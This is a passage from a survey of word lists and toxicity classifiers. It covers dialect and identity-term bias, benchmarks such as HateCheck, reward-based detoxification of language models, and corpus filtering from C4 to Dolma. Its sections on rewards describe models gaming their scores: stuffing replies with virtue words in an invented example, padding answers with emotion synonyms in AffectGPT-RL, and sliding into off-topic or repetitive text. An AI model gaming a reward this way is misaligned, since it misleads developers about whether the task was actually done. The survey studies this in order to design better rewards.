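where *FPR* is the share of all harmless test sentences wrongly flagged, *FPR*ₜ is the same share for sentences with the term *t*, and the sum runs over the terms. A model that treated every term alike would score zero.

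| | Original data | Random additions | Balanced additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Unevenness in false alarms | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Unevenness in misses | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

*Results from Dixon and colleagues.*

Balancing reduced the unevenness in false alarms by 29% while barely reducing accuracy on ordinary comments. But the method helps only with words that someone thought to check, and Dixon and colleagues wrote their list of 51 identity terms by hand. Template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. A follow-up paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), introduced a large test set of real comments, with crowd workers marking which identities each one mentioned.

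### African American English

Identity terms are easy to list, but a dialect is harder because it is spread across many words and constructions. Dialect also affects both how labellers read a comment and which comments reach the classifier.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective. "I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary way of saying "I saw him yesterday" in African American English, but Perspective gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

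To measure the problem, Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on the Davidson data and one on the Founta data. They used the dialect model from the C4 audit to sort tweets into AAE and White-aligned English. The classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the White-aligned ones. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned ones (87.5%). Human labellers had called most of the AAE tweets in that dataset offensive, so a classifier could be right most of the time by doing the same.

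Hatebase's terms probably contributed. A search for slurs is likely to find tweets in which AAE speakers use reclaimed slurs and to miss most of their other tweets. But the list can't be the only cause, because the classifier trained on the Founta data made the same kind of mistake, labelling 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned ones.

As in the C4 audit, the dialect model's reliance on swear words could exaggerate these gaps. Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the Davidson data was about 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American, a smaller gap than the one found using the dialect model. But nobody had labelled these tweets for offensiveness, so treating the gap as bias means assuming that the two groups' tweets are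 equally offensive on average.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether labellers would judge AAE differently if they knew it was AAE. They gave 1,351 tweets to three groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race.

| AAE tweets rated offensive | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
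|---|---|---|---|
| To anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| To the worker personally | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

*Share of "yes" answers. Workers could also answer "maybe".*

Workers who knew the dialect rated about a fifth fewer tweets as potentially offensive to anyone. Knowing the dialect had no statistically significant effect on whether they were offended themselves, but thinking about the tweet author's race did. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the changed labels. The experiment is still useful evidence that part of the bias enters before training starts, and that better instructions can remove some of it with little effort.

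### Trying to remove the bias afterwards

Removing the bias by changing the training method could avoid the expense of relabelling a large dataset. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried several such methods on the Founta data, counting both hateful and abusive tweets as toxic. They used a word list that Zhou has also recommended as a replacement for Shutterstock's. The list separates harmless identity terms, words for minorities that may be offensive (including slurs), and general swear words.

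Without correction, the classifier was 94.2% accurate, but it flagged 64.7% of harmless tweets that contained a swear word and 10.2% of harmless tweets that mentioned a minority group.

One method trains the main classifier together with a simple one that can only count listed words. The simple classifier already accounts for what those words predict, which pushes the main one to learn from everything else. Developers discard the simple classifier after training. A version based on swear words cut false alarms on harmless swearing to 43.7%, but accuracy fell to 89.7% and false alarms on harmless identity terms rose to 14.0%.

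A second method trains only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to classify, on the theory that a model can classify easy examples by using a shortcut. Accuracy stayed at 94.5% and the false alarm rate on identity terms fell to 6.3%, but the rate on harmless swearing hardly changed, at 62.0%.

Dialect bias was harder to remove. Zhou and colleagues tested the classifiers on tweets in African American English (AAE) and on about 12,000 tweets by users who had stated their race.

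| | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

*Results from Zhou and colleagues.*

Training on the hardest third lowered the rates for both groups of authors but left African Americans 1.84 times as likely to have a tweet flagged, up from 1.74. Relabelling brought the ratio down to 1.53. The team had GPT-3 rewrite the AAE tweets in White-aligned English, and if a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless too. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that had been labelled toxic. When the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand, they agreed with 84%.

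They warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, since it had probably seen little AAE. Still, the experiment gives a strong reason to spend effort on labels. Roughly correcting about one label in nine reduced dialect bias more than any change to the training method did, though most of the gap between the two groups of authors remained.

### HateCheck and ToxiGen

An ordinary test set shares the biases of the training data it came from. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) instead wrote their own test sentences, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. *HateCheck* contains 3,728 short English sentences in 29 groups, and each group tests one skill. Many sentences come in near-matching pairs, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants", so that a classifier can't succeed just by spotting the topic.

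The team tested two BERT models, one trained on the Davidson data and one on the Founta data, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. They used Perspective's score for identity attacks, with a cutoff of 0.5.

| Type of sentence | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate containing a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Harmless use of a reclaimed slur | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
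| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

*Percentage classified correctly, from tests in December 2020 and January 2021.*

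SiftNinja did well on harmless sentences only because it hardly flagged anything. The other three handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, while Zhou and colleagues' classifier flagged most of it. The results differ because Zhou's classifier had learned to flag abusive language of any kind, while these had learned to flag hate. A classifier can learn to ignore a word if it sees enough examples of the word's harmless uses, and the training data for both copies of BERT contained many tweets full of swearing that counted as "not hateful".

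It can't do that when the examples are missing. Both copies of BERT had the same design, but the one trained on tweets found with Hatebase's terms classified only 20.6% of neutral mentions correctly, against 58.7% for the other. The Hatebase copy also misclassified sentences about women roughly twice as often as sentences about other groups. It had probably learned its labellers' view of sexism. Davidson and colleagues noticed that the labellers treated sexist insults as merely offensive, and Röttger and colleagues counted "offensive" as not hateful.

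Perspective beat a word list at catching disguised spellings, such as missing letters, digits in place of letters, or spaces inside a word. It caught between 68% and 89% of hateful sentences that used them. It did worst on negated hate, where it mistook nearly every defence of a group for an attack.

HateCheck is better at finding faults than at ruling them out, because a classifier that avoids these errors on short, simple sentences might still fail on real posts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten more languages, but drops the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

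*ToxiGen* (2022) took the idea of balanced data much further than Dixon and colleagues did. It used a language model to write more than 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, with roughly as many harmless sentences as toxic ones for each group. Most of the toxic ones contain no obvious abuse, and some came from a method that looks for sentences a classifier gets wrong. In a check on part of the data, people mistook 90.5% of the machine-written sentences for human writing. Extra training on ToxiGen improved classifiers' performance on three datasets written by people.

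### Language models as judges

Many developers now judge whether a text is toxic with a general language model, as Mendu and colleagues did with GPT-4o, or with a guard model, which is a language model trained to check text for safety. Developers write the definition of harmful content into the prompt of guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The prompt could state that condemning a slur is not an attack, an instruction developers could never give Perspective.

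Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but point out that whoever writes the prompt now sets the definition, and that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. They want anyone who uses a language model as a toxicity judge to publish its settings and instructions. Their paper doesn't measure whether such judges penalise AAE or identity terms, so it can't show whether the old biases have gone.

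The closest evidence is from 2025, when Deas and colleagues found that most learned filters were biased against AAE, particularly in social media posts and song lyrics. But those filters were for pretraining data, and a current language model with careful instructions might do considerably better. HateCheck is an easy way to test this, but its sentences have been public for years, so a recent model may have learned the answers during training.

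## Word lists and toxicity scores as training rewards

Developers can also score a model's own writing with word lists and classifiers, then use the scores to change what it writes next. Some methods steer one reply at a time without changing the model, while others train the model so that the change lasts.

### From a score to an updated model

Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's weights would affect its error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. This doesn't work with a word count, because a reply either contains a listed word or doesn't. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the finished reply:

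1. The model writes a reply to a prompt.
2. Software scores the reply, by counting listed words or by running a classifier.
3. The software subtracts a penalty if the reply has become likelier than it was under the original model.
4. It compares the result with a baseline, such as the average for several replies to the same prompt.
5. Training makes the tokens in a reply that beat the baseline more likely, and the tokens in a reply that fell short less likely.

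The usual formula for steps 2 and 3 is

*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*π*₀),

where *r* is the score, *π* is the probability of the reply under the current model, *π*₀ is its probability under the original model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If a reply has become ten times as likely and *β* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23. Without a penalty, training could turn the model's writing into anything that happened to score well, including nonsense.

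### Steering towards a list of words

An early method left the model's weights alone. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered OpenAI's GPT-2 towards topics such as science and religion, using a plain word list for each. Before the model chose a token, their software calculated

log(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ),

where *p*₁ is the probability that the first listed word comes next. Unlike a count, this number changes smoothly with the model's activations, so the software could calculate how to nudge them to raise it. It made between three and ten nudges per token, with a drift penalty to keep the text fluent.

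Annotators judged 11.1% of GPT-2's ordinary passages and 46.9% of its steered ones to be on the target topic. Generating several steered passages and keeping the one that best matched the list raised the steered share to 51.7%. Fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.52 on a five-point scale.

Steering also made related words that weren't on the list more likely. One science passage used "question" and "philosophers" before its first listed word, "laws". Raising the probabilities of the listed words directly doesn't have this effect, and when the two methods were compared, it put 35.7% of passages on topic, against 47.8% for steering. A short list can therefore be enough to steer a model towards a topic, because the model already associates the listed words with related ones.

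To steer GPT-2 away from toxic text, Dathathri and colleagues replaced the word list with a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. With prompts designed to provoke racist output, the share of toxic passages fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. When the prompt only named a group, the share fell from 12% to 4% for "Jews" but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

### Banning the words outright

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) prevented GPT-2 from writing any word on the Shutterstock list that Google had used for C4 by setting the probability of each listed word to zero.

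Their test used about 100,000 first halves of sentences from the web, of which Perspective rated about 22,000 toxic. GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. The team counted how often at least one of the 25 got a Perspective score of 0.5 or more.

| Method | Signal | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | None | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Banned words | List | 0.81 | 0.43 |
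| Learned weight for every token | Weights learned from scored text | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Further training with toxicity tags | Learned classifier | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | Learned classifier | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Steering as in *Plug and Play Language Models* | Learned classifier | 0.49 | 0.17 |

*Share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, from Gehman and colleagues. The last row is based on 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25.*

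Banning the words on Shutterstock's list barely lowered Perspective's toxicity scores, even though Perspective relies heavily on swear words, as Gehman and colleagues acknowledge. A model can still write a threat or an insult in ordinary words. Learning a weight for every token worked only slightly better, which suggests that the problem was more with judging words one at a time than with Shutterstock's choice of words.

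The steering method's lead is partly due to its having fewer continuations per prompt, and so fewer chances to produce a toxic one. Each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2, so the team generated only ten per prompt. If all prompts of a type carried the same risk, unmodified GPT-2 would have scored 0.57 on toxic prompts and 0.23 on non-toxic ones with ten continuations. Because prompts differ in risk, its true scores with ten continuations must lie between these figures and the ones in the table.

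None of the methods reliably prevented toxic output. For 327 prompts, every model and every method produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher. Some of these prompts were harmless but ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

### Words against a classifier

In *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) compared a word-based reward with a classifier-based one for making GPT-2 politically neutral. They used each reward to adjust the model's internal state as it generated text, with a penalty for drift, so neither required retraining the model.

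For the word-based reward, the team took 250 typically liberal and 250 typically conservative words from news articles. They measured how far each new token was from the listed words in the model's embedding, so a near-synonym of a listed word counted against the model too. The reward was

*D* = *A*² + *B*² − |*A* − *B*|,

where *A* is the total distance from the liberal words and *B* the total distance from the conservative ones. It is high when a token is far from both lists and about equally far from each.

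The other reward came from a classifier trained to tell articles in liberal news outlets from articles in conservative ones. The reward was highest when the classifier gave both sides a probability of 0.5.

To measure bias, the team gave GPT-2 prompts that mentioned details such as a man's name, a US state or a policy. A second classifier scored the political leaning of the text GPT-2 wrote. The team defined "indirect bias" as the gap between the scores for one group, such as men, and the scores for all groups together. They also asked 170 people to rate passages from 1 to 7.

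| Method | Indirect bias | Bias rated by people | Readability rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 1.31 | 4.72 | 4.33 |
| Replacing listed words afterwards | 1.17 | 4.38 | 3.81 |
| Word-based reward | 0.63 | 4.15 | 4.46 |
| Classifier-based reward | 0.34 | 4.25 | 4.93 |

*Results from Liu and colleagues. Lower is better for bias, higher for readability.*

The classifier-based reward did much better on the automatic measure. But the classifier used for that measure was trained on the same news articles as the one used for the reward, so the two probably identify political bias in similar ways. People rated the word-based version as slightly less biased, though the difference was small and Liu and colleagues did not report a statistical test of it. The classifier-based version had a clearer advantage in people's ratings of readability.

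A model can exploit the word-based reward by avoiding politics altogether, which keeps its text far from both lists. People didn't notice this happening and rated the passages about as relevant to their prompts as the originals. Word lists also worked better when applied during writing than afterward. Replacing listed words in finished text hardly changed the automatic measure of bias and made the writing worse, while using similar lists to guide the writing cut measured bias by about half.

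### Reinforcement learning on a toxicity score

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, used the full procedure with a learned classifier. They trained a BERT model on data from a Jigsaw collection of 1.8 million comments. The model learned to predict whether a comment was toxic and which genders, religions, races and sexual orientations it mentioned. They hoped that predicting these identities would stop the model from treating identity terms as toxic. Learning the additional tasks raised its F1 on toxicity from 0.77 to 0.89.

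They then trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to continue prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The baseline in step 4 was the reward for the continuation the model produced when it always chose the most likely token. The penalty strength *β* started at 0.1, and the software raised or lowered it by up to 1% at a time to keep the drift, measured in natural logarithms, near 18. Over a 20-token continuation, a drift of 18 allows each token to be, on average, about two and a half times as likely as under the original model.

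| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Steering as in *Plug and Play Language Models* | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.04 | 0.005 |

*Share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 20, from Faal and colleagues.*

When the number of continuations was equal, steering hardly helped on toxic prompts and made results worse on the others. Reinforcement learning reduced toxicity far more than any earlier method. Perspective scored the continuations, which is a better test than using the classifier that supplied the training reward. Perspective and the classifier may still make the same mistakes, because Jigsaw runs Perspective and also supplied the comments used to train the classifier. Faal and colleagues used only automatic measures, so there are no human ratings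 to check the scores against.

In one example, the original GPT-2 continued "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being" with an insult, while the trained model continued it with an adviser "responsible for the team's budget". In another, the trained model turned a conversation with a woman into a plan for growing a company. Its sentences are harmless and still roughly English, but it seems to have learned to avoid toxic language by writing about business.

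When the team removed the drift penalty, the writing got much worse. One continuation ended by repeating "cour", and another repeated "with the relationship" to the end. Such repetition contains nothing toxic, so a toxicity classifier is unlikely to penalize it.

### Scoring the text a model learns from

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining, when the model has already learned to write toxic text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used toxicity scores during pretraining instead. The scores came from a learned classifier, Detoxify, rather than human ratings, and covered every sentence in a sample of 1.95 million documents from the Pile. Like the developers of PaLM 2, they labelled text instead of removing it, placing a good or bad marker before each sentence. They then had the finished model generate text only after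 the good marker.

The average toxicity score of the model's writing fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model did about as well on other language tasks as it did with ordinary pretraining. Training a model normally and adding the markers only in later fine-tuning reduced toxicity much less. This may help explain the poor result for toxicity tags in *RealToxicityPrompts*, where Gehman and colleagues added tags only in later training. They also tagged whole documents, and Korbak and colleagues found that tagging single sentences worked substantially better.

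The team also tried other ways of using the same scores. One discarded documents with poor scores. Another, a form of reinforcement learning on fixed text, multiplied each sentence's influence on training by *e*^(*R*/*β*), where *R* is the sentence's score. For toxicity, the markers gave the best balance between clean output and general ability.

Detoxify supplied both the markers and the final measurements, so the improvement partly measures how well the model learned Detoxify's scoring patterns. Because Detoxify counts all profanity as toxic, the model could have achieved much of the improvement by not swearing. The model was also very small by current standards, with 124 million parameters.

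The method doesn't require a learned classifier. In an experiment on code, the score came from a program that checks Python against fixed style rules, and the markers reduced violations there too.

### How a model games a word count

A model can easily score well on a vocabulary-based reward without doing what the developer wanted. Suppose a developer wants to make a model's advice more ethical and scores each reply by the share of its words that appear on a list of virtues: "care", "compassion", "duty", "honour", "kindness", "loyal", "respect" and "trust". A woman writes that her father has failed an eye test but wants to keep driving. For simplicity, the model has only three possible replies.

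| Reply | Score | Share before training | Share after, *β* = 0.1 | Share after, *β* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the keys away today. He could kill someone, and you can drive him to his appointments." | 0/17 = 0 | 90% | 28% | almost none |
| "Show compassion and respect. A loyal daughter would honour his wishes and trust him to drive." | 5/16 = 0.31 | 10% | 72% | 1% |
| "Care, compassion, duty, honour, kindness, respect, trust." | 7/7 = 1 | one in a billion | almost none | 99% |

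*Invented example.*

The last two columns follow from the reward formula. Training that maximised the average reward perfectly would multiply each reply's original share by *e* raised to the power *r*/*β*, then rescale the shares to add up to 100%. With *β* at 0.1, the factor for the string of virtues is about 22,000, which is far too small to make up for starting at one in a billion. With *β* at 0.03, the factor is about 300 trillion, and the string makes up most of the replies.

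The penalty therefore protects much better against gibberish than against fluent bad advice. The original model already gave the dangerous reply 10% of the time, so a modest reward was enough to make it the usual one. Raising *β* to 1 would limit that reply to 13%, but at that strength the reward hardly changes the model. Adding words to the list wouldn't help either, because the good reply's quality doesn't depend on its vocabulary.

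### A measured case

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AffectGPT-RL* while training a model to name the emotions of people in video clips. Human annotators had labelled each clip with any emotion words they liked. The reward came from matching the model's words to theirs, without a learned classifier. Software reduced each word to its base form, merged synonyms, and grouped related emotions using five "emotion wheels", which are charts that arrange specific emotions under broader ones. It then calculated the F1 score between the model's groups and the annotators'.

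Training raised the model's test score from 62.52 to 68.39, but the model began to answer with long strings of emotion words. The formula encouraged this in two ways. Adding synonyms didn't lower the score, because "happy, joyful, glad" counted as a single group. Listing extra guesses could also raise the average score. Suppose a clip has one correct group, which is equally likely to be sadness or anger. Naming one at random gives an F1 of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Naming both always gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

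The team fixed the problem by multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks when the model gives more words than the annotators did. They tried three versions. If *m* is the number of words in the answer and *k* the number of labels, the factors for an answer that is too long are:

| Factor | Value for 6 words and 3 labels | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log *k*/log *m* | 0.61 | 68.05 |
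| *k*/*m* | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| 1/(*m* − *k* + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |

*Test scores from Lian and colleagues. The middle column follows from the formulas.*

All three stopped the long answers with little loss, although the harshest also made the reward deteriorate during training. The model that gave the long answers had the highest test score, because the test used the same matching formula as the reward. Choosing a model by score alone would therefore have kept the problem, which Lian and colleagues found by examining the answers.

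The trained model also did this on other tasks. When it only had to classify a clip as positive or negative, it tended to list finer shades of emotion, and its scores dropped slightly.

A length penalty works here because the exploit relied entirely on excess length. It would not help in the invented driving example, where the bad reply is one word shorter than the good one.

### Rewards for moral values

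None of the systems above takes its reward from a moral foundations dictionary, and such a reward would be especially easy to game. A reply that recommended cruelty could score points for care, because the dictionary's care category includes words for vices as well as virtues. A developer could count only the virtue words, but that would bring back the problem in the driving example.

The eMFD has an additional problem, because its score depends only on the matched words. It gives "pocket" an oddly high care weight, the second highest of any word. A reply whose only match was "pocket" would score at least as high as any reply without the top-ranked word, however kind that reply was. Reinforcement learning would push a model towards words like "pocket".

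Zangari and colleagues note that simple lexicons often miss moral judgments that depend on context. Projects that try to give models moral values have made context central to their designs. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) describes a system that trains several "Moral Value Agents" separately and combines their answers to suit the situation. One example is a company deciding whether to automate, where efficiency conflicts with employees' well-being. This way of combining answers doesn't depend on how each agent was trained, so either a lexicon or a learned model could in principle supply the training signal.

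*Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) also starts with five agents and scores their output with a learned classifier. A language model splits each agent's answer into short moral statements. The classifier compares these statements in pairs and produces one set of scores for each of five moral values. The system uses the scores to combine the answers of agents that are already trained, so the scores are not a training reward.

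According to Lian and colleagues, developers base rewards on fixed rules where software can check the result, for example by running tests on a program the model has written or checking that an answer is in the requested language. They use another model to score replies for safety and helpfulness, which no simple rule can check. A program that passes well-designed tests does at least part of what the developer wanted, but a reply can be full of moral words and do none of it. Learned scores can also go wrong, as the repeated fragments in Faal and colleagues' experiment showed, so they need the drift penalty as much as word counts do.

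## How builders of training data have used word lists since 2021

Word lists stayed in use after the 2021 audit of C4, but the builders of several large corpora stopped deleting pages for containing a single listed word. Some compared the number of matches with the length of the page, or checked the page's web address instead of its text. Others published the number of matches and let users decide what to remove, or switched to learned classifiers. Over the same period, many developers of leading models published less about how they filter.

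C4 itself also remained in use. Meta included it in the training data for LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an open reconstruction of that data, RedPajama-V1, in which C4 supplied 175 billion of about 1.2 trillion tokens. The builders of Dolma also added C4 to their corpus after running it through their own filters, which couldn't restore the pages that the Shutterstock list had removed. Both corpora also contain a much larger body of web text collected without the list, so the missing pages matter less in them than they did for T5.

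### Flagged-word ratios in ROOTS

BigScience, an open research project with more than a thousand participants, built the ROOTS corpus to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model. Participants chose and documented the sources for 62% of the corpus. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of web text based on Common Crawl. BigScience used its word lists only on the OSCAR portion.

The lists were meant only to remove pornographic spam, and BigScience asked contributors to avoid false matches even if that meant missing some spam. The lists left out words for sexual orientation, so a page could not be removed for containing the word "gay". The filter removed a page if listed words made up too large a share of its text. At a cutoff of 1%, for example, a 200-word advertisement with three listed words would be removed, while a 3,000-word article on sexual health could contain 30 and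 be kept.

This filter removed about 1% of documents in each language, compared with 7.6% for the list in C4. According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, all the filters together removed 17.2% of the English documents and from 5.2% (Basque) to 48.8% (Bengali) in other languages. Most of those documents must have failed for reasons other than flagged words, such as repetition or too many special characters.

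Another filter removed pages that contained too few function words, such as "the" and "of" in English, using lists that contributors wrote for each language. BigScience found this to be one of the best ways to detect text that no person had written. It probably also caught some pornographic spam, since a page of search terms has few function words whether or not the terms are on a blocklist.

For its ROOTS corpus, BigScience took OSCAR web text only in the 13 languages for which native speakers could set the filtering cutoffs. Google, by contrast, had word lists for only 25 of mC4's 101 languages when it applied its bad-word rule. After filtering, the English web text in ROOTS still tended to have higher flagged-word ratios than the English sources participants had chosen by hand.

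### Web addresses in RefinedWeb

The Technology Innovation Institute's team screened pages for RefinedWeb, the 2023 corpus behind its Falcon models, by web address instead of by text. It checked each address against a list of banned sites and against words in three grades of severity. The team had found that rules like C4's, applied to the text, could easily block medical and legal pages. It also avoided learned classifiers, except for identifying languages, and cited the C4 audit as one reason for its concern about bias.

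The team chose those words by inspecting the data by hand, guided by the pages that the toxicity classifier ToxicBERT had rated highest. They did not use the classifier itself to remove anything.

A web page's address often indicates the page's purpose better than a single word in its text does. A hospital may use a listed word in a leaflet but is unlikely to put two listed words in the leaflet's address. Checking addresses also takes little computation, because the software can reject a page before extracting its text. However, a pornographic page with an ordinary address will pass the filter.

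The method does little about hate speech. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* breaks down the list of banned sites by category, and about 4.52 million of the 4.57 million entries are adult sites. Only 390 are listed under hate and racism.

Those entries came from UT1, a set of blocklists that Fabrice Prigent updates two or three times a week. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a version of OSCAR, explains that UT1 is normally used to control internet access in schools. UT1 covers sites that are mainly pornographic, as well as social networks and other sites where users might post adult material. This may explain why the RefinedWeb team found blogging platforms on it. A school might reasonably block a whole platform to keep pupils away from a few of its pages, but a corpus that does the same loses thousands of harmless pages. Like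 Google with the Shutterstock list, corpus builders had borrowed a list made for a different purpose. Unlike Google, the RefinedWeb team looked for the resulting mistakes and removed the harmless sites from the list.

### Optional tags in RedPajama-V2

For their second corpus, RedPajama-V2, Weber and colleagues let users decide how to filter. They kept 113 billion web documents in five languages and published 46 measurements for each document in the higher-quality part of the collection. One measurement is the number of matches with the Shutterstock list, and another records whether UT1 lists the document's website. Users can apply C4's rule by keeping only documents with no matches, choose another cutoff, or ignore the count.

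Users of word lists have set different cutoffs. For *LiLiuM* (2024), a family of language models for online shopping, eBay kept documents with fewer than five matches. *Suri* (2024), a dataset for teaching models to write long texts that follow instructions, allowed no matches. Its texts also had to be between 2,048 and 5,024 words long, which makes the zero-match rule especially strict. If harmless text matches the list by chance once in 10,000 words, the rule removes 19% of harmless texts at the shorter length and 39% at the longer one. eBay's cutoff would remove fewer than one in 5,000 even at the longer length, although the real difference is smaller because matches cluster. But eBay's rule ignores length, so an 80-word pornographic advertisement with four listed words would pass.

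*Suri* also used a word list to keep religious writing, which is not generally considered offensive, from taking up too much of the dataset. Its builders excluded any article in which more than 0.05% of the words came from a religious dictionary. Two such words are enough to exclude a text of 2,048 words. Depending on what the dictionary contains, a biography of that length could be excluded for mentioning a church and a bishop.

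Weber and colleagues trained small models on differently filtered versions of RedPajama-V2. Two versions differed only in whether they applied all of C4's rules or just those that remove individual lines.

| | All C4 rules | Line rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | 36.7 | 36.4 |
| Perplexity on the Pile | 41.8 | 32.4 |
| Perplexity on Paloma, another varied collection | 67.9 | 52.9 |

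*Results for models with 468 million parameters, from Weber and colleagues. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.*

The full C4 rules barely changed the benchmark score but made the model much worse at predicting varied text. The word list may have contributed, since it is one of the rules that remove whole pages. But C4 also discards pages with curly brackets, and the Pile contains a lot of computer code, so that rule alone could explain much of the decline.

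### A second check in Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens and used a word list to back up its website block lists. It blocked sites known for adult content and sites that its own safety standards ranked as harmful. To find adult sites missing from the block lists, it used "dirty word" counting, a method that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) credits to C4. The paper doesn't give the words or the cutoff.

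When a word list backs up another filter, a larger share of the pages it flags will be harmless than if it checked every page. Suppose 4% of web pages are adult, and a word count flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. If it checked every page, 79% of the pages it flagged would be adult. If a block list had already removed nine-tenths of the adult pages, the figure would fall to 27%, because there would be far fewer adult pages but just as many harmless ones. Requiring several matches, instead of flagging a page at the first listed word, helps reduce these mistakes. Some later filters for hazardous topics apply the word list first and then use a classifier to make the decision.

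### Learned classifiers in Dolma

The Allen Institute for AI published Dolma in 2024, a year after RefinedWeb, and used classifiers for the task where the RefinedWeb team had avoided them. Its researchers first compared sets of cleaning rules by training models with 1.2 billion parameters. C4's rule about final punctuation worked better alone than all of C4's rules together, so they kept only that rule and dropped the others, including the word list. This comparison doesn't isolate the word list's effect either. Gowtham and colleagues left the same list out of their corpus in 2026.

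To remove toxic text, the Dolma team trained two fastText classifiers on comments released by Jigsaw, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. The team scored each Common Crawl sentence separately and deleted those above the cutoff, so a false positive removes one sentence instead of a page.

The Dolma team's filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates removed largely different text, though the team had expected overlap, since a badly written page might also be offensive. The combined removals left the team short of text, so it chose the looser toxicity cutoff. *Dolma* also acknowledges that existing methods of detecting toxicity discriminate against minority groups. Training on Jigsaw's comments could introduce the biases already found in other classifiers trained on them.

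For Reddit posts, the team also used labels supplied by users. It dropped posts whose authors had marked them as unsuitable for under-18s, and everything from 26,123 forums that Reddit had banned or that contained adult material. The team counted a forum as adult if users had marked more than 10% of its posts as unsuitable for under-18s. These labels depend on people using them honestly, but an author knows what a post is about, whereas a word list gives only indirect evidence of its subject.

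### Old books and newspapers

Arnett and colleagues faced different problems with Common Corpus, a large collection of public-domain text, much of it from the 18th and 19th centuries. Insults have changed since then, and scanning errors add stray capitals and garbled letters. Deleted text is also harder to replace than deleted web pages, because the supply of digitised historical writing is limited.

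A classifier trained on modern text didn't solve the problem. It gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to a Bible passage about which foods are forbidden, possibly because of the archaic language. A French description of church bells, with inscriptions in capital letters, scored 0.97.

The team therefore built its own classifier, Celadon, in three steps:

1. People scored a small set of texts, about 15, from 0 to 3 in each of five categories. The categories were bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, plus violence.
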